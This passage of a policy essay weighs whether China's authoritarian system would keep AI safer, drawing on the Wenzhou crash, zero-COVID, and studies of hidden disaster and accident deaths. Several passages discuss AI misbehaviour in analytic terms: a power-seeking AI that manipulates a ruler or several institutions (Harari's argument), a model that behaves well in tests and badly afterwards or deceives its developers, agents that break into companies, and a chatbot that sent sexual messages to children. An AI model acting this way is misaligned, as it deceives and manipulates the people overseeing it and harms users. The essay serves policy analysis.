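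Loyalty is harder to judge with software than pollution is to measure with an air monitor, because people change their behaviour to avoid punishment. Farrell and colleagues' argument is therefore more persuasive for politics than for physical measurements. A government could also take a similar approach to AI safety, for instance by requiring developers to send automatic records of what their agents do straight to a regulator. The records would help only if someone at the regulator was free to report problems.

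### Order for the Party and safety for the public

Regime stability and public safety are different aims, and they conflicted after two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, in eastern China, in July 2011, killing 40 people. The public needed to know what had failed because many other trains depended on similar equipment. But officials had reason to limit embarrassment over a prestigious national project. Workers buried part of the wreckage within about a day, and propaganda officials told journalists not to investigate.

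Public anger then led the government to change course. It reduced train speeds, suspended approval of new railway projects, and in December published a report that blamed faulty signalling equipment and poor management. Dozens of officials faced punishment. The government protected passengers only after silence had become more dangerous to its reputation than disclosure.

This suggests a limit to the third premise. A ruling party has less reason to act against a danger that nobody outside a laboratory can see than against one that makes people angry. People in Wuhan could see the stalled cars in the street, but the public has no way to notice a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

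Officials were also responding to unrest when they imposed the earlier robotaxi freeze. Regulators stopped approving new robotaxis for several months, from late 2024 to early 2025, after Wuhan residents protested that the cars would take taxi drivers' jobs, The Straits Times reported. The freeze may have calmed the city, but it did not make robotaxis safer.

Chinese enforcement against AI misuse can protect the public, but it could also punish people for accurate warnings. By September 2026, a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). It targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, and violations of minors' rights. Action against impersonation protects ordinary people from fraud. The ban on false information is riskier because officials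 decide what is false. Wuhan's police punished the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumours when his warning about the COVID-19 outbreak was largely right. An engineer who warned the public about a Chinese AI system could face the same accusation.

Chinese officials also have less reason to look for harm to people abroad. In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, a chatbot app from the Shanghai company MiniMax, from its store worldwide. ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found that the app's characters sent sexually inappropriate messages to children (Singh, 2026, *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns*). Neither MiniMax nor Apple had stopped the problem before journalists found it. MiniMax runs a separate version of the app in China, which may have stronger protections, so the case shows little about how safe Chinese children are.

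Sania and colleagues found that AI systems directed by executive authorities, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight in both democracies and autocracies. A government can therefore monitor companies closely while its own police use AI without independent oversight.

### A policy that ended within weeks

China's zero-COVID policy casts doubt on the fourth premise, that an authoritarian government's policy will last. For almost three years officials used mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns to try to stop every outbreak. Xi Jinping defended the policy at the Communist Party's congress on 16 October 2022. Officials eased some rules in November, and protests spread later that month after a fire in Urumqi, in north-western China, killed ten people. On 7 December, 52 days after Xi's speech, the government abandoned most of the remaining restrictions.

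The country was poorly prepared, as only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster dose by November. As infections surged, the authorities narrowed the definition of a COVID-19 death and stopped publishing daily case numbers. They eventually reported about 83,000 hospital deaths from early December to early February. A study in *JAMA Network Open* estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 0.7 million to 4.4 million, because the study had to rely on university obituaries and internet searches. Even the low end of that range is more than eight times the official figure.

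Zero-COVID kept China's death rate below those of many democracies for most of the pandemic. But ending the policy was dangerous, because leaders who had publicly committed to it had little reason to prepare for its failure, and officials who openly planned an exit might have seemed disloyal.

An AI policy could fail the way zero-COVID did. If the government promised that its AI systems were under control and encouraged hospitals to rely on them, officials might resist admitting a serious fault until they had to withdraw the systems all at once. Democracies reverse AI policies too, as Trump did with Biden's executive order, but companies know in advance when an election could bring a change. China has so far kept the binding AI rules it brought into force, so a reversal like the end of zero-COVID is only a possibility.

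### Whether one ruler is easier to capture

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictatorships are especially vulnerable to an AI that seeks power. Such an AI might learn to manipulate a democratic president but would still face Congress, courts, state governors and the press, whereas in a dictatorship it might need to manipulate only one suspicious ruler. Harari compares such a ruler to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control much of the information that reached him.

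On this account, a dictator's suspicion makes him easier to exploit. Suppose a security system warned a ruler that his defence minister was planning a coup. He could lose his life if he ignored a true warning, but acting on a false one would mean removing a loyal minister. After enough such decisions, the system's warnings would in effect determine who held power.

Veitch adds that a ruler's usual methods of control do not work on AI agents. The ruler can promote or imprison a human adviser, but an agent has no career or freedom to lose, and it only imitates loyalty. Veitch thinks this will make authoritarian states less secure.

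Harari's picture of a single centre of power is too simple for China, where ministries compete and Party officials rely on many sources of advice. A ruler who fears betrayal also has a strong reason to keep AI away from decisions about his own security, or to use rival systems that check one another. Even if a state cannot threaten an AI system, it can threaten the people who run it.

Democracies might also be less protected than Harari suggests, because dividing power helps only if the people who hold it get their information from different sources. If an AI had a 30 percent chance of manipulating each of three independent institutions, it would have a 2.7 percent chance of manipulating all three. But if officials in all three relied on the same AI model for advice, a fault in that model could affect them together, and the chance would be closer to 30 percent. An AI could also influence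 voters directly.

Harari's argument is still a good reason to doubt that central control makes AI safer. The authority that lets a ruler stop a system at once would also let anyone who controlled the ruler keep it running.

### Disaster deaths by type of government

No well-known study compares AI accidents by regime type, and researchers have compared natural disasters across political systems more often than technological accidents. In a 2005 article, the economist Matthew Kahn examined deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Fewer people died from disasters in rich countries than in poor ones, although rich countries did not have fewer disasters. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

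The published numbers probably understate the advantage Kahn found for democracies, because autocracies may hide some of their deaths. However, surviving an earthquake depends on building standards and rescue services, which are only loosely related to whether a country deploys new technology safely.

Democracy may also matter less than how well a government works. In *"Gimme Shelter"* (2017), Anna Persson and Marina Povitkina found that democracy was associated with less harm from natural disasters only in countries with good institutions. Where institutions worked badly, democracies tended to do worse than authoritarian states. On this evidence, a capable autocracy might deploy AI more safely than a badly run democracy.

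Comparisons of industrial accidents have a more serious reporting problem. From 2004, the Chinese government set ceilings on accidental deaths for each province, and officials who exceeded them risked losing promotions. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that reported deaths were just below the ceiling much more often than just above it. Actual deaths would not follow this pattern, so officials had probably altered some of the figures. A researcher who trusted the figures could conclude that strict targets had made workplaces much safer.

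Authoritarian governments also seem to exaggerate good news. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night, which officials cannot easily fake. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent. Both studies give reason to distrust official figures on a subject where the government wants to look successful, though neither measures AI safety.

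### Why few known Chinese AI incidents is weak evidence

American companies disclosed several break-ins by AI agents in 2026. No break-ins by Chinese agents are publicly known, but some of the same uncertainty applies to that absence. Erich Grunewald warned in Tomás B.'s forum thread that Chinese secrecy would hide early signs of danger, and gave the suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19 as a recent example. Another commenter replied that leading laboratories publish little in any country and called them "equally opaque". That reply was more convincing in 2025, before the American disclosures.

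A lack of reported AI incidents is stronger evidence that few occurred when incidents are more likely to become public. Suppose a country had ten serious AI incidents, each with an independent 50 percent chance of becoming known. The chance of hearing about none would be about 0.1 percent, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence that far fewer than ten had happened. If each had only a 10 percent chance of becoming known, the chance of hearing about none would be about 35 percent.

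Someone who initially thought zero and ten incidents equally likely would, after hearing of none, still give ten incidents a 26 percent chance in the secretive country, but only a 0.1 percent chance in the open one. The percentages are invented, but they show why a lack of reported incidents should reassure us much less about China than about the United States. A lack of reports from China is still some evidence, because a very large number of incidents would be hard to hide completely.

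The Chinese government may know more about serious AI incidents than the public does, since companies must report them. If companies report honestly, officials could correct faults across the industry without publishing anything, and the first premise would be truer than it looks from outside. But foreign developers would learn nothing from those reports, and Chinese researchers outside the companies involved might learn nothing either.

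Radiation from Chernobyl crossed the Soviet border, so Swedish scientists detected the accident before Soviet officials announced it. A Chinese model that broke into a foreign company would also leave evidence there. But if the model deceived its developers or damaged systems inside a Chinese laboratory, no instrument abroad could detect the incident.
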